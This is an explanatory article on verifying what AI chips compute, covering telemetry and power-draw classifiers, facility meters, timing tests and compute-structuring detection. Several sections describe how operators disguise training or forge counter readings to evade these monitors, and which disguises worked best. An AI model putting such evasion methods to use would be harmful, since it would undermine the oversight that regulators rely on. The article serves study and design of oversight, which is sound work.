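# Workload verification and on-chip mechanisms for governing automated AI research

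## Automated AI research and the chips it runs on

Workload verification means checking what a group of computer chips is computing, usually on behalf of someone who does not operate them. On-chip mechanisms, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms, report on or restrict how a chip is used. They can be part of the chip, its built-in software or an attached device. AI governance researchers have proposed both for AI chips, or accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors that do the arithmetic of AI at high speed. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers.

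The proposals gained urgency in 2026 because AI companies were handing more and more of their own research to AI systems. In a letter that July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has analyzed the letter. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development (R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and its automation as any use of AI that speeds up this work. That includes a tool that completes a programmer's line of code. "Automated AI research" has a narrower meaning, in which AI systems propose, code, run and judge experiments with little human work.

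### Training and inference

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, typically on a much smaller set of examples and at a small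 fraction of the original cost.

Inference is the use of a model after training. The model's weights stay fixed while it produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chatbots use inference to write replies. Agents, which are models that software allows to act over many steps, use it for work such as editing files and running commands.

The same chip can usually do all of this. A GPU used to answer customers' questions in the morning can be used to train a model in the afternoon, and reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of work in a single job, because the model generates attempts and is then trained on them. Someone who knows where the chips are therefore still knows little about what they are being used for.

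### One research cycle on a cluster

A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to share one job. A workload is the computation that a chip or cluster runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. All six leave some trace on a cluster when AI agents do the work.

A researcher who wants a cheaper way to train a model might give the goal to a group of AI agents. The agents' model runs on one part of the cluster, where drafting plans and writing code are both inference. An agent changes the training code and submits a job. Scheduling software finds free chips, and a small model trains on them for minutes or hours. The small model is then tested, which is also inference. The agent reads the scores, drops or alters the idea, and submits another job, while other agents do the same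 in parallel. Ideas that work go to a larger trial, and the few that succeed there are used in the next big training run. When that run ends, the new model replaces the old one on the chips that run the agents, so the next cycle starts with better AI researchers.

Anthropic has run a small version of this loop with each model release. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a second project, Anthropic left more of the work to AI agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings on an open problem, whether a weak model can reliably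 supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

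### How much of the research AI systems do

The laboratories count different things, so their counts cannot be combined into one figure. Code is the easiest to count. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff, reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers that figure almost certainly too high as a measure of productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

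Delegation of whole tasks is a more relevant measure. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues put the share of the company's R&D work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. The release also covers the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. 杨's account of it for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, adds that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the tasks and is fully autonomous in none of those that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working in the company at the same time in August, which is a large inference workload even without counting the experiments.

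At OpenAI, agents began working more total hours than people during the summer. By mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher by agent usage was spending more than $600 a day on inference at list prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record the same month, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

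The evidence that AI systems do much of the work in AI research is considerably stronger than the evidence that they make AI progress faster. The evaluation nonprofit METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), the assessment found that the company develops its systems about twice as quickly as it did a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check how METR reached this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Public tests of the models gave mixed results in the summer. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

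### Why software gains reach installed chips first

AI can improve AI in several ways, some much faster than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes between better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less time. Putting a better chip design into production and making a stock of the new chips takes many months. Building new chip factories takes years.

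Some software gains arrive faster still. If an agent finds a way to run a model with half the computation, the company can load the new code onto its present chips and run twice as many agents, perhaps the same day. Chan and colleagues build this into their model of the feedback loop, in which the automated workforce grows in proportion to the efficiency of inference. The stock of chips stays the same. A gain in training efficiency has to wait for the next training run, but it needs no new hardware either. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone halves the computation needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. (Forecasts of how much progress might accelerate rest on such numbers, and so does the dispute over whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold software back.)

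The AI chips already installed could support a large amount of automated AI research once the software exists. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. They count about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens as one researcher's day, because models produced that many in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. Dividing the two gives 20 million researcher-days of output per day, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. This estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

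Restricting chip sales limits how many chips a buyer can add, but better software raises the output of every chip the buyer already has. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such controls presuppose an ability to check who uses a chip after the sale, and for what, but do not provide one. The best-known laboratories also do not hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Sales restrictions can still slow the growth of a cluster, but to affect research on the chips already in it, a government needs a way to see or limit their use.

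### Counting computation

The usual unit for the size of an AI workload is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a cluster of identical chips the total is

total compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time

A chip's peak rate is the most FLOP per second it can perform. Utilization is the share of that peak the workload achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

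A chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's widely used H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second at 40% utilization, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> per day. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000. If utilization drops to 20%, both times double. An outsider checking a company's figure for training compute could get the number of chips from purchase records and the peak rate from a data sheet, but would need evidence from the running cluster for utilization and running time.

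Laws already use such totals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in under three days, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari notes that regulators depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to confirm them.

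A threshold for single training runs is also poorly suited to automated research. If the whole budget of Anthropic's $18,000 project had gone to chips like the one above, at an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would have bought 9,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Several hundred projects of that size would together stay under the European threshold, and a research cluster can run many of them side by side without any single run coming near it.

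### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari groups hardware mechanisms by purpose. Monitoring detects how someone is using computing power, verification establishes that a claim about that use is true, and enforcement constrains or penalizes use that breaks a rule. A power meter at a data center is an example of monitoring. If the operator claims that the cluster only serves a chatbot, the meter's readings may be consistent with that claim without proving it, because other workloads could draw the same power. In verification, the operator making the claim is the prover, and the verifier needs evidence that is reliable even if the prover is lying. A chip that slows down once its license expires is an example of enforcement, and it can work without any record of what it was computing.

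Enforcing limits on one kind of AI research can also shift computing power to other kinds. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the share of GPUs used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Use for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction reduced the work it targeted, but most of the chips were still used for research. A rule meant to slow research as a whole would also have to cover the work that replaces whatever is restricted.

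Many verification and enforcement schemes depend on a few tools from cryptography and computer engineering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A nonce is a number used only once, which a verifier sends with a question so that the prover cannot pass off an old answer as a new one. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Manufacturers can often update it, which lets them add some functions to chips already in data centers.

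## Recognizing training from telemetry and power draw

A chip's power draw, temperature and memory traffic change with the work it does. Workload classification uses these measurements to infer what kind of workload is running, without access to the code, the data or the model's weights. In experiments on single chips and small servers, classifiers identify ordinary workloads correctly about 97% to 98% of the time. They are less accurate on disguised training, and they cannot be more reliable than the instruments that take the measurements.

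### How a training step differs from inference

To process a token, a model passes numbers through its layers from first to last. Inference needs only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which goes back through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. These values are called gradients, and an optimizer then uses them to update the weights.

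The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token costs about three times as much as running the model on it:

training = forward pass + backward pass = 1 + 2 = 3 units per token

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on disguise. An operator can change when the energy is used but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training. However, a verifier cannot apply the ratio directly without knowing how many tokens the chip has processed, and a busy chat service may use as much energy as a training run. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, does not separate the two either. Of the 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari ran on an H100, 35% had an arithmetic intensity within the range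 of training. Patterns over several seconds are much better at distinguishing training from other workloads.

On a single chip, the optimizer update is the most distinctive part of training. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic units busy. The update performs only a few operations per weight but moves a lot of data, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data moves to and from memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports recordings in which the update appears as a short, deep dip in power with its own mix of frequencies.

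Training on many chips adds a slower cycle to the power draw. Each chip typically works on different examples, so the chips have to combine their gradients over the network before they update the weights, and they draw less power while they do so. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures of about one cycle per second. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronized, their dips add up and can be visible in the power supply of a whole building. Inference usually has no such shared cycle, because serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, which spreads the power fluctuations over many frequencies.

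### From readings to a verdict

Early proposals relied on cloud companies to classify workloads. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could check customers' workloads on behalf of regulators. The companies already record which hardware a customer rents and for how long, and they track power use and network traffic to keep their services running. Heim and colleagues judged that these records would probably be enough to recognize large-scale training and inference. Identifying finer details, such as the type of training data, would require access to the customer's code or data. The paper also lists robustness against evasion as an unsolved problem.

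Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be recognized from counters that Nvidia builds into its GPUs, and how robust the method is. Their software takes nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic to and from the host computer. Polling these counters does not measurably slow the chip.

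The program cuts the readings into overlapping windows, typically 30 seconds long, and reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features. Ordinary statistics, such as the average and spread of each signal, make up 117 of these. Others describe timing. Autocorrelation, for example, compares a signal with a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds, and is high when the shift matches the period of a repeating pattern. Other features measure how quickly memory use grows and how often the chip goes idle.

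A random forest then uses the features to classify the window. It consists of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes for a type of workload. The votes give an estimated probability of training, and the program flags the window if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the version meant for deployment, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. The second does not use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so that its results depend less on the particular chip or model.

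The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-center chip. There were 867 training runs (about half of them disguised), 352 inference runs and 185 other runs, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Classifiers built with data from eight GPU models were over 99% accurate on the ninth in every case. Those built with data from a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-center chips, so a verifier needs examples from varied hardware.

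Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Retraining on a disguise brought detection of it to 100%. Average accuracy was about 92% on disguises held out of the training data, which are a better guide to what a real evader might invent. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the held-out attempts that used several GPUs. It did worst on a single-GPU disguise designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's internals, detecting it only 43% of the time. All of these tests used one server with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari think training will probably remain distinctive in larger clusters because it requires so much communication, but they have not yet tested this.

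### Counters and external probes

These results assume that the counter readings are genuine. A cloud provider can reasonably assume this when it monitors customers, because it controls the machines on which they run their programs. The assumption fails when the provider is the one being monitored, and Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI companies run their own data centers or have close ties to the firms that do. An operator who controls the software can invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier cannot fix this.

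Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on hardware protections. The operator must be unable to alter the counters, the readings must reach the verifier over a signed channel, and the chip must be able to prove it is running the right monitoring program. They also tried a partial cross-check with an ordinary smart plug on a desktop computer. For undisguised work, each extra watt on the GPU's counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some disguises made the rest of the computer draw far more power than usual, which the plug recorded but the GPU counters missed.

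Gargiulo and Kulp took their measurements outside the chip, by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe is a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, and it took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Two random forests separated AI from other work and training from inference, using 30 features of the signal's shape and frequencies. They sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work, even though none of the test recordings came from a language model in the training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper probe might do nearly as well.

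Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in four ways. When tested on a disguise absent from its training data, the detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the dip of the optimizer update. They chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings, so its false-alarm rate on new workloads is less certain. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% across the four models for which they report slowdowns.

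The probe avoids the problem of forged counters, but someone has to install it and guard it against tampering, probably with inspectors on site. The evidence also comes from a single chip, and the only inference recorded was prompt processing (prefill), in which a model reads its input. The recordings don't include decoding, in which the model generates its answer one token at a time, although chat services do a great deal of it.

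### One meter for a whole facility

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 such probes. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter on the whole facility's power supply could replace them. Such a meter is slower and records the combined draw of every job in the building, so it misses the fine detail of the optimizer update, but it can still detect the cycle of computing and communication.

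The main difficulty is that this cycle drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and overheating or network congestion can lengthen the steps for seconds or hours. A test for a sharp peak at one frequency then fails. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving frequency. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each of 23 frequency bands stands out in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

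score = (total contrast along the path − number of bands jumped) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of a band's power relative to the frame's median. A real training cycle is strong in every frame and drifts slowly, so its path has high total contrast and few jumps. Random fluctuations may produce spots of high contrast, but joining them usually takes many jumps. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

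In simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of large training runs in a five-minute window, with false alarms in 1% of windows. Under moderate drift, the detection rate of the test for a peak at a fixed frequency fell to 23%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%. Some sites may install power-smoothing equipment to protect the grid. This could flatten the signal, and the meter would then have to go between that equipment and the chips.

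The tracker detected at least 95% of disguised runs in 43 of the 46 settings tested. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows without slowing the chips, but here too the disguise made training less efficient. In a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach the same error, or 81% more after tuning. It is unknown whether the increase would be similar for a leading model.

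No real facility has supplied data for this method. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with recordings. They also designed the test to find one dominant run. Their comparison facility included four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, so a modest amount of training counts as normal background.

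A regular power cycle can also occur without training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on five such loads, and all three labeled each load as training in at least 97% of recordings. The loads included inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, and the chip's own power controller switching up and down. Another load ran a complete training step and then discarded the new weights. No power meter could distinguish it from training, because the chips do the same work. For an honest operator, the more practical worry is that bulk evaluation of models, a routine part of AI research, could be mistaken for training because it repeats forward passes in step.

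Recognizing the type of work is also a different problem from measuring how much work is done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone only weakly constrains the amount.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

The methods so far depend on examples of training, so they may miss an evader's workload that is unlike any of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead has the operator declare what a chip will do. The verifier records the chip doing it, and any later departure from those recordings raises an alarm.

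Kimpson again used a current probe on one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity with a small language model. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector, an isolation forest, splits the data at random until each window of the recording is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate. Although the forest learned only from declared activities, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways.

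For continuous monitoring, Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the typical delay before an alarm was 3 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time, so the result is consistent with a rate of up to six alarms an hour during inference. None of the disguises was tuned to this detector.

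The reference recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. The verifier would notice that failure at once, but a contaminated reference is more dangerous. If training takes place during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training work. The test work has to resemble what an evader might hide, since a monitor with a contaminated reference may still catch obvious training. Recording on several days matters because a monitor whose reference came from a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of answer generation from other days.

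An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI test programs, such as large matrix multiplications, kept the system in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. An operator who serves many models under changing demand would have to declare far more than three workloads, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works as the list grows.

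Kimpson tested how well an existing classifier transfers to a new set-up by applying both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training ran alongside inference, but it also flagged every window of prompt processing as training. The other version flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. A classifier that Kimpson trained on data from the monitored chip did nearly as well as the declaration check, so much of the difference seems to come from whether the training examples cover the site's legitimate work.

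### Tests that trust neither the chip nor its host

Verifiers may have neither trustworthy counters nor physical access to the chip. For that case, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the chip problems and timing its answers. If other work is using the chip, the answers arrive late. Each problem contains a nonce, which rules out answers prepared in advance. Different problems load different parts of the chip. Matrix multiplications, for instance, compete with AI models for the same arithmetic hardware, so a larger model running at the same time causes a longer delay.

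In their memory test, the verifier first fills part of the GPU's fast memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it then requests a hash that the chip can compute only by reading that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's slower memory to make room for a model, the answer takes longer. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, long enough to detect over a network connection. A 72-billion-parameter model needed so much memory that it pushed out some of the test data and caused a detectable delay.

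Such tests can show that a chip is busy or that something else occupies its memory. They do not distinguish training from inference, and the models in the experiments were running inference. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and report no false-positive or false-negative rates. The continuous puzzles use power and slow legitimate work. The memory test hardly affects speed in their measurements, but it reserves a large share of the GPU's most valuable memory. It is better suited to checking that a chip declared idle is idle than to monitoring a working cluster.

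The five methods place trust in different things, and their positive results mean different things:

| Study | Evidence | What the verifier must trust | Meaning of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters | The counters, the channel that carries them and the monitoring program | Probably training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | The probe and its physical security | Probably training |
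| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility, simulated | The meter and its position | A regular cycle like that of training |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | The probe and the reference recordings | Work unlike the declaration |
| Monfared and colleagues | Response times | The verifier's own clock, and that no other machine can answer fast enough | A busy chip or occupied memory |

### False alarms across a fleet

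Even a classifier with 98% accuracy may not be reliable enough for enforcement, because the value of its alarms also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored chips that are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62% of the runs were training, and when their classifier flagged a window as training, it was right 97.4% of the time. A much smaller share of its flags would be correct where nearly all chips do something else.

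Suppose a regulator checks one window from each of 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are training. With a detection rate of 98.9%, the classifier flags 989 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,000 chips, or about 3,029. Of the 4,018 flagged chips, only 25% are training. The result changes with the base rate as follows:

| Chips that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
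|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

Repeated checks make the problem worse if every flag counts. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that never trains would collect about 88 false flags a day. The regulator can raise the threshold, which would miss more training, or require several flags in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of three false flags in a row would be 0.0306<sup>3</sup>, about 3 in 100,000, and only about three of the 99,000 chips that aren't training would be flagged in a given set of three windows. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because if one kind of inference resembles training, the classifier will probably keep flagging it on every chip that runs it, for as long as it runs.

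Even a low alarm rate on one chip becomes a heavy burden across a large fleet. Kimpson's experiment had one alarm in 8.8 hours, which would mean about 270,000 alarms a day on 100,000 chips. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, so such trials have to be much longer before anyone can plan inspections around their results.

A meter on a whole facility has the advantage that there are far fewer facilities than chips. Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to combine a day's windows without letting false alarms pile up. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from the facility without its dominant training run. The p-value, p, is roughly the share of those that score at least as high. Each window then contributes a factor of

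e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and the system raises an alarm when the product of all the factors so far exceeds 1,000. Without a dominant run, the factors average about 1, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the meter runs. A middling window, with p = 0.5, contributes a factor of 0.7 and lowers the product. A window that outscores all 5,000 comparisons contributes about 35, so two of these at the start are enough for an alarm.

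In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the method raised three false alarms. Within a day, it caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise, although that disguise hid most of the individual windows. If the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds, a regulator watching 1,000 compliant facilities should expect at most about one ever to set off a false alarm.

That limit holds only if the comparison windows resemble the real facility and its false alarms are independent. A compliant site that runs bulk evaluations in a steady cycle would violate both conditions, and longer observation would only make a false alarm more likely. The regulator could reduce the problem by setting the threshold with recordings from that site, made while inspectors know no large training run is under way.

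## Classifying a cluster that runs automated research

Automated research mixes training and inference, as do many other uses of a cluster, so a classifier that only distinguishes training from inference cannot identify it. A rule about automated research has to use some other property of the work that an outsider can observe.

### Four workloads seen from outside

Suppose a company uses part of its cluster to run agents that write and review code for its own research. The chips run ordinary inference, in which the model reads a prompt, often a long one full of code, and then generates text. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites readings from cloud data centers in which these two phases are distinguishable. Training in those data centers left only about 3% of headroom below the maximum power draw, because many chips peaked at the same moment, while inference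 left about 21%. An observer with such readings could probably tell that the agents' chips are not training a model, but could not tell from them that the text is code, or that the code is for training the company's next model.

A cluster running automated research looks nearly identical to one serving the same model to customers. Research agents and customers' coding assistants send similar prompts to the same weights on the same type of chip. Customer demand may rise and fall with the working day while agents run through the night, but a company can fill its quiet hours with either kind of work. The clearest difference is in network traffic, because answers to customers leave the building and most of the agents' output stays inside.

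Reinforcement learning is harder to label. Most of it is inference, and according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, developers typically update the model every few minutes. If a chip generates attempts for nine minutes and then trains for one, a perfect classifier would label 18 of the twenty 30-second windows as inference and two as training. A regulator who required three training windows in a row, to reduce false alarms, would never get an alarm. If the company generates and trains on separate chips, most of the chips never train.

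A meter on the whole facility has a similar problem. Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times per second, so they would miss an alternation that takes minutes, although their method might catch the quick training steps within each update. Published accuracy figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning either. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of training runs by type has no category for it.

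When a cluster runs thousands of small experiments, a classifier on each chip should work much better than a facility meter, since each experiment is a training run. Kimpson and colleagues note that the combined power fluctuations of independent inference servers grow only with the square root of their number, and the same should hold for experiments that are not synchronized. If 100,000 chips work on one training run, their power falls by roughly 30% at each exchange of gradients. If they work on 1,000 unrelated experiments, the dips come at different moments and mostly cancel, which leaves fluctuations of about 1% (30% ÷ √1,000). In the simulations, the run to be detected had 90% of the peak power of all the AI work, but a building full of small experiments has no run that dominant.

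### One large run or a thousand small ones

Most compute thresholds apply to a single training run. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, for example, required developers to report any run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A research program can use just as much without any reportable run:

1,000 experiments × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP = 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second per chip, as in the earlier example, one of these experiments takes 29 days on 100 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips can run all 1,000 at once in 29 days, the same time it would need for the single large run. Each experiment uses only 0.1% of the threshold. If a regulator lowered the threshold to catch them, the company could switch to 10,000 experiments of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the rule would also start to cover much smaller developers.

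An aggregate threshold adds up a company's work over a period, such as a month, so the company can't stay under it by splitting the work. But a total that counts only training leaves out the agents, and would include only the one minute in ten that the chip in the example above spends on updates. Any fixed threshold also allows more capable models as software improves. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues use, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year from now.

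Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose a limit on large training runs as one of their example goals, partly because the size of a pretraining run is sometimes a proxy for risk. They expected that agreements might later have to focus on inference or post-training. Automated research uses a lot of both.

### Splitting work across providers

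A company can also rent chips from several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole project. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues consider it fairly easy to detect within one provider's data centers but much harder across several providers, where nobody holds all the records.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that shared records would solve most of this. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that each provider checks its customers' identities and records basic measurements of every job, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. The reports can identify customers by number instead of name.

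Their method first marks a job as potential training if it exceeds any of three levels: total operations, operations per second, or data traffic between machines. For a legal limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they suggest a marking level of 10<sup>24</sup>, which is low enough to catch the pieces of a divided run. The program then adds up each customer's marked jobs. It always counts jobs that ran one after another together, since each could have continued training the same model. It counts parallel jobs together only if they exchanged a lot of data, because the parts of a single training run have to share their updates. If the combined total or speed is too high, the customer is due for an inspection.

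The speed limit is meant to make evasion too slow to be worthwhile. Seferis and Fist would set it so that training a leading model below the limit takes at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the limit would be about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, equivalent to 2,600 of the example chips. They point out that disguising a job cannot reduce the computation or traffic it needs. Rahman and Tajdari object that the scheme still depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines. The low marking levels reduce that dependence but lead to more unnecessary inspections.

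The amount of data that the parts of a split run must exchange keeps changing. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments on models of up to a billion parameters that cut communication by a factor of 500, and argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave visible exchanges at regular intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expresses less confidence that these exchanges would stay visible. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could deliberately lengthen the gaps to obscure the pattern. Ansari thinks that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if such methods keep scaling.

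Seferis and Fist note that their method fails for parallel jobs that need almost no communication, and separate research experiments are such jobs. In the example of 1,000 experiments on 100 chips each, fast links between the machines might cause every job to be marked as potential training. But the experiments share only their results, perhaps a few pages of text, so the program would not add their compute together. It would add up successive experiments on the same 100 chips, but these would take 79 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while the customer would use more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year in total.

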